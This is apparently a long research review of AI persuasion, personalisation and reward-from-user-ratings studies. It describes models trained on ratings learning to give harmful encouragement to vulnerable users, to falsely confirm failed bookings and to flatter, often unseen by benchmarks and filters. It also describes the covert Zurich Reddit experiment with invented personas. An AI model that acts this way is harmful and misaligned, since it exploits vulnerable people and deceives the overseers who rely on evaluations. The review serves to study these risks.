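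### How far the results conflict

The last two experiments differ most clearly in how relevant the personal details were to the decision. Age and income affect which investments suit a person, but a hobby has no bearing on how much a city should set aside for a flood barrier, so an analogy with gardening makes the message longer without giving another reason. The flood assistant also told participants that it was using their background, which may have made them suspicious. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

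The effect of personalisation also depends on the outcome measure. Rahman and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. On this scale, participants moved towards the AI's ranking by 27.6 points with personal arguments and by 27.4 without them. This looks much more like AISI's result than the change in rankings does, although the published figures leave a margin of error of about 10 points either way on the difference. If someone rates two companies at 60 and 58, raising the second by 3 points reverses their order but is only a small change on the scale. A small average change of opinion could therefore alter many choices between close alternatives, such as two similar products or two candidates.

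The experiments also gave the non-personalised AI different amounts of information. In the investment study, it already had each participant's first ranking and the reasons for it, and personalisation added life circumstances and values. AISI's first experiment counted the initial opinion and its explanation as the personal data. The 0.43 pp and the doubled odds therefore measure different things.

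Some of the apparent conflict comes from studies that had no unpersonalised version for comparison. Yazan and colleagues cite three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every chatbot used participants' stated preferences. An analysis afterwards ranked personalisation as the most effective strategy, but a fourth experiment included a chatbot without personalisation and found no significant difference.

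For political opinions, AISI's estimate is the best available, because only its experiments were large enough to measure an effect below 1 percentage point. The results of the debates with GPT-4 are compatible with it. For personal decisions, the investment study is good evidence that arguments about someone's own circumstances can change their choices, but it is one experiment with 240 people and three close options. It would be a mistake to apply AISI's estimate to advice about money, health or relationships, where the right answer often depends on facts about the person.

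### Five days of advice

All of the experiments above tested a single session or a short series of unconnected ones. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. In one group, the model was given no information about the participants. In the second, it received a summary of their earlier conversations, and in the third, a profile written from a long questionnaire about their background, personality, hobbies and recent life events.

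Most outcomes did not depend on personal data. People in all three groups felt closer to the model over the five days and found it more competent and useful. Personalisation did not add to this closeness, increase regret about sharing information, or lead people to accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance on the last day.

Personalisation made people less willing to follow the model's advice at first. After the first session, willingness was 0.35 standard deviations lower in the group with conversation summaries and 0.41 lower in the group with questionnaire profiles. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. But on the first day there were no earlier conversations to summarise, so the model in the summary group had instructions to personalise but no summaries to use. The instructions must therefore explain the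 drop in that group, and they may explain part of the drop in the questionnaire group.

Willingness to follow advice then rose faster in the group with questionnaire profiles than in the group without personalisation, by about 0.05 points a day on the study's scale. By the fifth day, this had closed roughly half of the initial gap of 0.39 points. A single session would have been misleading about this system, and five days may be too short to show where the trend ends.

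This study did not measure persuasion, because the model had no position to defend and nobody had trained it to change anyone's mind. The results are therefore limited evidence of what a model used to persuade people could do with five days of contact. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they did not test richer data such as emails or browsing history, traits that a model infers itself, or training with a personalised reward model.

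People in every group mentioned more personal facts, feelings and experiences as the days passed, and the increase was faster when the model remembered earlier conversations. Participants did not report that the conversations with memory were more intimate than those in the other groups. A persuasive system with a memory may therefore collect a fuller profile without asking for one, from people who do not notice that they are telling it more.

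## Training on user ratings when a few users are vulnerable

The persuaders in the experiments above argued for positions that researchers had chosen, whereas a chatbot trained on user ratings is rewarded for any response that gets a thumbs-up. People may give one because the advice was good or because it was what they wanted to hear. Companies can collect these ratings for free and in large numbers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) first showed that training on them can produce a model that treats most users well but harms the few who rate harmful responses highly.

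An exploitable user is someone who can be led to give a harmful reply a high reward. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable".

### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to many users simulated by a second language model, which rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated and worst-rated conversations stood in for those with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then updated the model to make replies like those in the best-rated conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated ones less likely. They repeated the process with the updated model and new simulated users until the ratings stopped rising.

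The update method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single replies labelled good or bad, which suits real ratings because users normally judge one reply at a time instead of choosing between two. A simpler method that only imitates the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. Williams and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from the ratings and that a stronger training method would make it worse.

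Each rating stays attached to the conversation that produced it, including whatever the user revealed there. The reward therefore reflects how that particular user responded, and the model can learn which replies get high ratings from which users.

### Four settings

The researchers built four settings in which they expected ratings to reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | Situation | What the training produced |
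|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes an urge, such as gambling, drinking or theft | Encouragement to give in to it |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error | False confirmations, or attempts to put the user off the booking |
| Advice on an action | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Advice that leaves out the risks |
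| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Strong agreement, even with extreme opinions |

In the first experiments, every simulated user was exploitable. The original model behaved well in almost all of the situations tested, apart from some of its advice on actions, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The model produced these replies without being instructed to try them. Its replies vary slightly each time, and whenever a more indulgent one earned a better rating, the next update made such replies more common. The same happened with three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

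The model exploits a different weakness in each setting. In the therapy setting, manipulation works only on users who prefer encouragement to honest advice, which many people would not. In the booking setting, anyone, however careful or independent, might give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation, because users cannot see that the booking failed.

### When only 2% of users were exploitable

Few people seeking help want a therapist to encourage their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. The model received notes on each simulated user's age, occupation, problem and character, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. Exploitable users had traits such as depending heavily on the chatbot's advice, and they gave high ratings to encouragement. The notes described the other users as independent, and these users gave high ratings to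 sound advice.

Even when only 2% of the users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from the notes. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of exploitable users fell.

One comparison, from a model trained with 10% exploitable users, works like a paired-profile test because the two versions of the user differed only in one trait described in the notes. In both, a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him get through his shifts. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the model urged him to take the dose. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family, the model praised his three days without the drug and suggested other ways to stay alert.

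### Why targeting earns the highest reward

Nobody asked for this behaviour, but a small example with invented ratings shows why the training favours it.

| Policy | Exploitable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for exploitable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Encouraging everyone would lower the ratings sharply, so a model that could not tell its users apart would give sound advice. A model that can tell them apart gains another 0.12 by encouraging only the 2%. The gain comes from personalisation, as in the earlier calculation for persuasive messages, but here it rewards harmful advice. A company that watched only its average rating would see an improvement, even though the model had become dangerous to one user in fifty.

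Williams and colleagues liken the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker normally plants a backdoor by tampering with the training data, but here the behaviour came from training on ratings, without an attacker, and the trigger was a description of a person. They add that users could create a backdoor themselves, even by accident, if their ratings taught a model to behave harmfully whenever its input contained their profile.

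### What the model can use as a cue

The notes in the main experiment made exploitable users easy to identify, because a trait like gullibility is almost a description of the weakness. The researchers therefore tried other cues, with half of the users exploitable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from the colours than from the traits, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted it to be careful.

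They also removed the notes. When the opening messages contained only faint hints, the model had difficulty telling exploitable users from the others in one exchange but did so easily in two. When the opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on what users said next, and it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Those errors matter more when exploitable users are rare. With the invented ratings above, encouragement raises the average rating only if the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. Suppose a cue appears in 75% of exploitable users and 20% of others. If half of all users are exploitable, someone with the cue has a 79% chance of being one of them. If 2% are, the chance is only 7%, and encouraging everyone with the cue would lower the average rating. At 2%, a cue has to be more than 49 times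 as common among exploitable users as among others for acting on it to raise the average rating.

The notes in the 2% experiment were that reliable because the researchers wrote dependence into one group's notes and independence into the other's. Real profiles are usually noisier, which is a reason to expect less precise targeting in practice. But the threshold depends on how much other users dislike the reply. If mild flattery lowers their ratings by one point instead of six, a cue only about eight times as common among vulnerable users as among others is enough. Mild forms of the behaviour could therefore spread on weaker evidence about the person than extreme forms would need.

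### Checks that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test measures whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. A second measures whether the model praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

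The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. None of these tests includes a dependent person asking for permission to gamble, so none contains the trigger for the harmful behaviour. The behaviour did carry over to some other situations. For example, a model trained only on advice about risky actions also lied about failed bookings.

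The researchers then tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing examples from publicly available safety datasets into the training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though they improved the benchmark scores. This is probably because the safety examples lacked the cues that marked exploitable users, so the model could learn to behave well on those examples without changing how it treated exploitable users. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have become more confident in a model that was about as harmful as before.

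Filtering worked better. Before the update, another language model, GPT-4o mini, judged each conversation and removed those with harmful replies. The researchers gave the judge a general question about harm, a list of principles or a five-point scale. In a further version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

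With the filter in place, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, for example by recommending other dates or destinations. The judge could see the error message and had instructions to treat hiding it as deception, but it let many of these replies through. The new behaviour is also harder for customers to discover. They would find out about a false confirmation at the airport, but if they are talked out of booking, they may never learn that there was an error.

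In the therapy and political settings, the model became harmful even though the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. The borderline conversations that passed the filter were enough to push it toward harmful behavior.

Asking the trained model to write out its reasoning before replying did not make it safer either. The model almost always justified the harmful advice in its reasoning, usually as being for the user's own good, even though it had not been trained with written reasoning. Some of the reasoning mentioned the user's dependence on the chatbot, which would have alerted anyone who read it. But a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its reply, so harmless reasoning is only weak evidence that the model's policy is safe.

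The most promising check was to have a judge model examine replies to the training conversations. It detected the blatant cases in the therapy and political settings, but only the developer has those conversations. An outsider can run a paired-profile test, which would have exposed the therapy model immediately if the tester had varied how dependent the user seemed. Testers would be much less likely to think of varying an arbitrary trait such as the user's favourite colour, so they could miss a model that responded to it.

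### How far the simulation can be trusted

The researchers created the exploitable users by instructing the model that played them to favour encouragement. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit such people, but it cannot show how many exist. Some situations were also artificial, since the booking tool always failed and users who took harmful advice reported good experiences afterwards.

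The models were small, and it is hard to know whether the problem would be better or worse in today's far more capable ones. A stronger model's safety training may be harder to undo, but the model may also be better at recognising what each user will reward.

The conversations lasted one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it did with the shorter conversations. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the slow influence over weeks that appeared in the simulations of recommender systems.

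They respond to doubts about realism by arguing that the result matters even if the simulated users are unlike most people, because it is enough for a few users in a hundred to sometimes reward harmful replies. This is a good answer to the objection that most users are sensible. It is less convincing on whether a model could recognise the exploitable minority among real users, whose profiles don't label them as such.

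Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from real people taught models to convince their evaluators that wrong answers were right. This supports the claim that models learn to exploit the people who rate them. The study does not test whether models target particular people, because a model in ordinary training has no information about individual evaluators and can exploit only weaknesses that evaluators share.

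### What real users reward

The best evidence on whether real people reward harmful replies comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The study used automated classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them and writing messages that a user sends word for word to a partner.

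In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, which was the most common kind of risk. In about one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once. That rate is well below 2%, and vulnerable users are not necessarily exploitable.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the model's advice or adopted its judgements and seemed to regret it, but above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Training on these ratings would therefore encourage responses that give users false beliefs without their noticing, while discouraging mistakes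 they recognise.

Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People may also have been grateful for help with a personal problem, however good or bad the help was. The data are consistent with some users being exploitable but cannot identify which ones.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and on 2 May a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the longer account, the problems also included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

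OpenAI trains its models with rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

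OpenAI had seen some cases in which a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory does so in general. This is the only part of either account that involves personal data, and OpenAI did not say what the memories contained.

Before the release, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy specifically, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

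The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If training raises ratings by flattering people, a test that counts ratings will show the flattery as an improvement. The hypothetical policy that encouraged only exploitable users would have passed for the same reason, scoring 8.02 against 7.90.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

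OpenAI then promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned a trial phase for users who want to give early feedback. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation, so that users could adjust the model's behaviour. Personalisation may reduce the pressure to please everyone with one personality, but it also gives a model trained on ratings more information about who is rating it.

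In this case, ratings helped make a deployed model more flattering. The case does not show that the model singled out vulnerable individuals, and neither account reports a test for that. The change was conspicuous because it affected ordinary conversations, yet it passed every formal check. If it had affected only a small group, the testers would probably not have noticed it.

### Rewarding hearts

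Meta has published a more controlled test of the same idea. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving predicted hearts no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight.

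In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the high weight raised it by 28%, or 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores fell too. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said goodbye more often, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. With the high weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said it at every turn.

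The goodbyes are a harmless version of the effect Williams and colleagues found, in which training turns a cue in the data into a habit. They are easy to spot by searching for the word. More worryingly, the reward model tended to penalise justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. It was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

The reward model scored each reply using up to ten turns of conversation, so it could have learned that different users give hearts to different kinds of reply. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people are likely to reveal a lot about themselves. Han and colleagues reported results by topic, not by type of user, so the increases may have come from a warmer tone towards everyone rather than from adapting to individual users.

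### Harm without personal data

Rewarding a model for appealing to an audience can also make it less honest, even when the model knows nothing about the individuals in that audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions of each message, and the models learned to imitate the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages that a separate model flagged before and after training with the second method.

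| Problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

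Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by a large amount. Some of the increases are too small to mean much. For example, the test used 1,024 products, so if each had one pitch, Llama's misrepresentations rose from about 23 to 27. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

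The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its abstract but come from different training methods. The method that increased sales by 6.3% increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. These "sales" are choices by simulated customers, but El and Zou also tested one model on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This confirms the gain in persuasiveness, at least for choices in a survey.

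The reward here was aggregate, because the models learned only what most of the audience preferred. They had no information about who would read a message, so they could not target gullible readers with false claims. The harm was therefore spread across the messages, and a check on a random sample could measure it. With an individual reward, the same pressure can concentrate the harm on a few people, whom a random sample may miss.

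### Keeping ratings at a distance

One possible remedy is to take the main reward from people other than the users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators compared replies, and a reward model based on their choices guided the reinforcement learning. Meta also built models to predict users' reactions, but the data on those reactions remained noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two of these predictions, whether a user would keep chatting and whether they would give a thumbs-up, to help select example replies for the chatbot to imitate. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

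Over-optimisation still occurred when Meta relied mainly on annotators. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor in more than 70% of comparisons, yet real engagement fell. Version 12 also used far more emojis, which Meta corrected in later versions. Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The annotators were choosing the more engaging reply, so the method protects users from the flaws of raw ratings but not from a system designed to keep them talking.

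Sharma and colleagues tested a different reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They gave Claude 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful deference, such as requests to settle a personal moral question, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change how often the chosen reply encouraged such deference. The result is better than raw ratings would suggest, but a reward model that is neutral towards such deference would not counteract another part of training that encouraged it.

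Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of using annotators, which is that the model usually cannot distinguish one from another. This advantage shrinks when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as some of Meta's did, because people reveal things about themselves as they chat. Withholding stored notes about users during training would be limited in a similar way, because in the experiments without notes, two exchanges were often enough for the model to identify whom it could exploit.

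## An undisclosed test on Reddit users

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began testing personalised persuasion on people who had not consented and did not know that an AI was writing to them. By contrast, AISI's participants had agreed to take part in research, and Williams and colleagues' users were simulated. The Zurich researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum with almost 4 million members and the source of Park and colleagues' data. It suits such a test because members ask for counterarguments and publicly award deltas to persuasive replies.

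### From posting history to reply

According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a language model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 to answer. The system then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.

| Condition | What the writing model had to work with | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
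| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalisation | The post and five inferred attributes of its author | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Community aligned | The post, after training on old comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters, for comparison | | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

In the personalisation condition, a second language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The researchers do not report checking how often these guesses were right.

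For every post, the system produced 16 candidate replies. Another language model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the winning reply, and one of the project's accounts posted it after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, typically about 15.

### What the system had and what it lacked

The experiment did not use reinforcement learning on the people it targeted. The researchers recorded the deltas those people awarded but did not train any model on them.

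Otherwise the system contained most of the full mechanism. It built a profile of each person, gave it to the policy, and used best-of-k selection with k = 16. The selection step was weaker than AISI's because the judge had not been trained on real changes of opinion. The community-aligned model came closest to training on a reward, since it imitated only comments that had earned deltas. Users across the forum awarded those deltas, so they amounted to an aggregate reward.

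This model did worst, and AISI also gained almost nothing from imitating successful conversations. The Reddit comparison is less controlled, because the community-aligned replies came from GPT-4o alone and the others from a mixture of three models.

For each person in the personalisation condition, the researchers had a profile, a message and an outcome, which are the data needed to reward a model for persuading that individual. The condition produced only about 30 deltas, far too few to train a model, but an operator who ran such accounts for years would collect more. In its 2026 study of expert persuaders, AISI withheld nearly all transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with persuasion outcomes could be used to train persuasive models. On ChangeMyView, both the arguments and the deltas are public.

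### How far to trust the success rates

Personal data added 1.2 percentage points to the generic rate. If the three groups were about equal in size, that is two extra deltas among roughly 160 posts, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The result is compatible with both the small gain in AISI's experiments and a substantial one. The measured gain may be small partly because the personal attributes were crude, as Park and colleagues found that demographics did little to predict changes of mind on the same forum.

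The comparison with human commenters is less reliable, although the difference looks much larger. The researchers randomised posts between their own conditions, but human commenters chose which posts to answer. The AI accounts also replied early, though the researchers report that the result held when they controlled for timing.

A bigger problem is that the researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts the accounts commented on, because those posts later disappeared from the forum. If people who stay unconvinced are more likely to delete their posts, the reported rates are too high. The researchers don't say in the draft whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas across all 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. That is still well above 2.7%, though the two figures are based on different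 ways of counting comments.

Some accounts also lied about who was writing. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A personal story can persuade a reader who would have resisted the argument alone, and the draft does not separate the effect of the story from that of the argument. Users also award deltas on the spot, as a courtesy, and nobody asked these users a month later what they thought.

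The researchers wrote the draft, a short abstract, while the experiment was still running, and abandoned the study before publishing a full paper. Its figures are good evidence that AI-written comments can do well on this forum, but not a reliable measure of how well.

### How it came to light

The accounts ran for about four months, until March 2025. That month the researchers wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators to disclose the test, a step in the plan that the university's ethics commission had approved. The moderators' statement to the forum, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), gives no sign that they had suspected anything before.

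The researchers claim that no user ever suggested that an AI had written the comments, but some users may have suspected it without saying so. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing fake AI accounts under that announcement, so members probably risked breaking the rule if they accused anyone in an ordinary thread.

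When the moderators published their list, Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for violating its terms of service, but 13 others were still active. Nothing in the statement suggests that Reddit had linked the accounts to one another or recognised that they were part of a persuasion experiment.

The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling their members on 26 April 2025. Reddit responded publicly two days later, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit had suspended all the listed accounts by then.

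### The objections and the defence

The main objection is that nobody consented. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and the moderators would have refused permission if asked. The moderators also objected that the AI had targeted people "in personal ways that they did not sign up for", using details taken from their old posts. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the test "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University was more concerned about the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are arguing with people.

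The moderators also complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values, which the ethics commission had approved, to personalised and fine-tuned arguments without asking the commission again. The switch matters for the results too, because the later comments may not have come from the same procedure as the earlier ones.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They pointed out that people on ChangeMyView ask for arguments against their own views, and that a researcher had checked every comment for harm. The check was evidently lenient, since the researcher approved a comment written in the voice of a man recalling sexual abuse at 15.

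The university's ethics commission formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. But it considered the risks minimal and the insights important, so it thought suppressing publication would be disproportionate. It also had no legal power to do so.

The moderators answered that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. That design is more ethical, but it measures how good hired raters think an argument is rather than whether it changes the mind of the person who posted. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, notes that the raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, whereas the Zurich accounts reached the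 98th percentile of users by deltas. A false life story may count for more with the person who posted than with a rater, and Linch finds the covert test more realistic because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too. Field evidence was therefore needed, but that does not settle whether these researchers were entitled to collect it in this way.

### Traces that only Reddit could see

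Each person who posted saw a fluent reply from a stranger, but Reddit had records of all the replies. Given how the test was designed, those records should contain several patterns.

One signal is timing, because people answer a new post at varied intervals, many quickly and some much later. The project's accounts drew their delays from a bell curve around 15 minutes, with a minimum of 10, so across a thousand posts their delays would cluster conspicuously. Another signal is that the posts were split among more than a dozen accounts, which would therefore seldom have answered the same one. The system also had to collect the poster's last 100 contributions before each personalised reply. One such lookup would be unremarkable, but hundreds, each followed by a comment to the same person, would stand out in access logs if the requests could be tied to the accounts.

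The accounts also earned deltas at a suspiciously high rate, which only a small fraction of regular commenters match. Reddit could have checked whether the high scorers shared devices or network addresses.

Some evidence was public, such as each account's comment history. A reader might have found incompatible life stories there but had no reason to look. The inferred profiles, the 15 rejected drafts for each post and the assignment to conditions existed only in the researchers' files, so Reddit could have found coordinated accounts without learning that their arguments were tailored.

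A paired-profile test, in which an auditor posts the same opinion from two accounts with different histories, would have been difficult here. Only a third of posts received personalised replies, and chance decided which of many possible drafts was selected. The auditor would have needed hundreds of near-identical posts, and the forum's members would have noticed them long before the auditor had a result.

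### AI against expert persuaders

On ChangeMyView, the AI competed with whoever happened to comment. AISI has since tested AI against stronger human competitors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either a human or a leading AI model, without being told which. The first three were about UK policies and measured changes of opinion in much the same way as AISI's earlier experiments.

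| Human persuaders | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best of 1,154 workers, chosen by a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

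The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. This makes the Reddit result harder to explain, because people on a forum can take as long and write as much as they like. The AI may have had an advantage there because it wrote every comment carefully, which few people do, or because it invented identities.

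In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years fundraising for the charity. Little money was at stake, and the canvassers had to communicate with strangers by typing.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was also no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

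### Signatures on real petitions

People who change their opinion may not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To sign, people had to open a separate page and enter their name and email address. Across two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, the share rose from about 21% to about 40%, according to *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026).

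The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first experiment and statistically insignificant in both. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The most effective strategy for getting signatures, with an effect of 23.7 percentage points, let the model choose among all the techniques as the conversation went on. The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

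This limits what readers can conclude from AISI's earlier estimate for personal data, because the 0.43 pp gain was in agreement, not behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues list personalised messaging among the things researchers now need to test on behaviour. A profile might be more useful to someone looking for sympathisers who have not yet acted, because it can show who they are. These experiments did not measure that.

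### Why the effects are hard to find outside the laboratory

If AI can do this in seven minutes, its influence should perhaps be visible by now. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and about 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans lost heavily, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If the ads had been changing minds late in the campaign, Tadepalli would have expected the polls to underestimate Republicans instead.

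The election result is weak evidence, since many things influence voters and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. It also concerns ads, whereas AISI tested conversations. Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that canvass by text message are more informative. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied.

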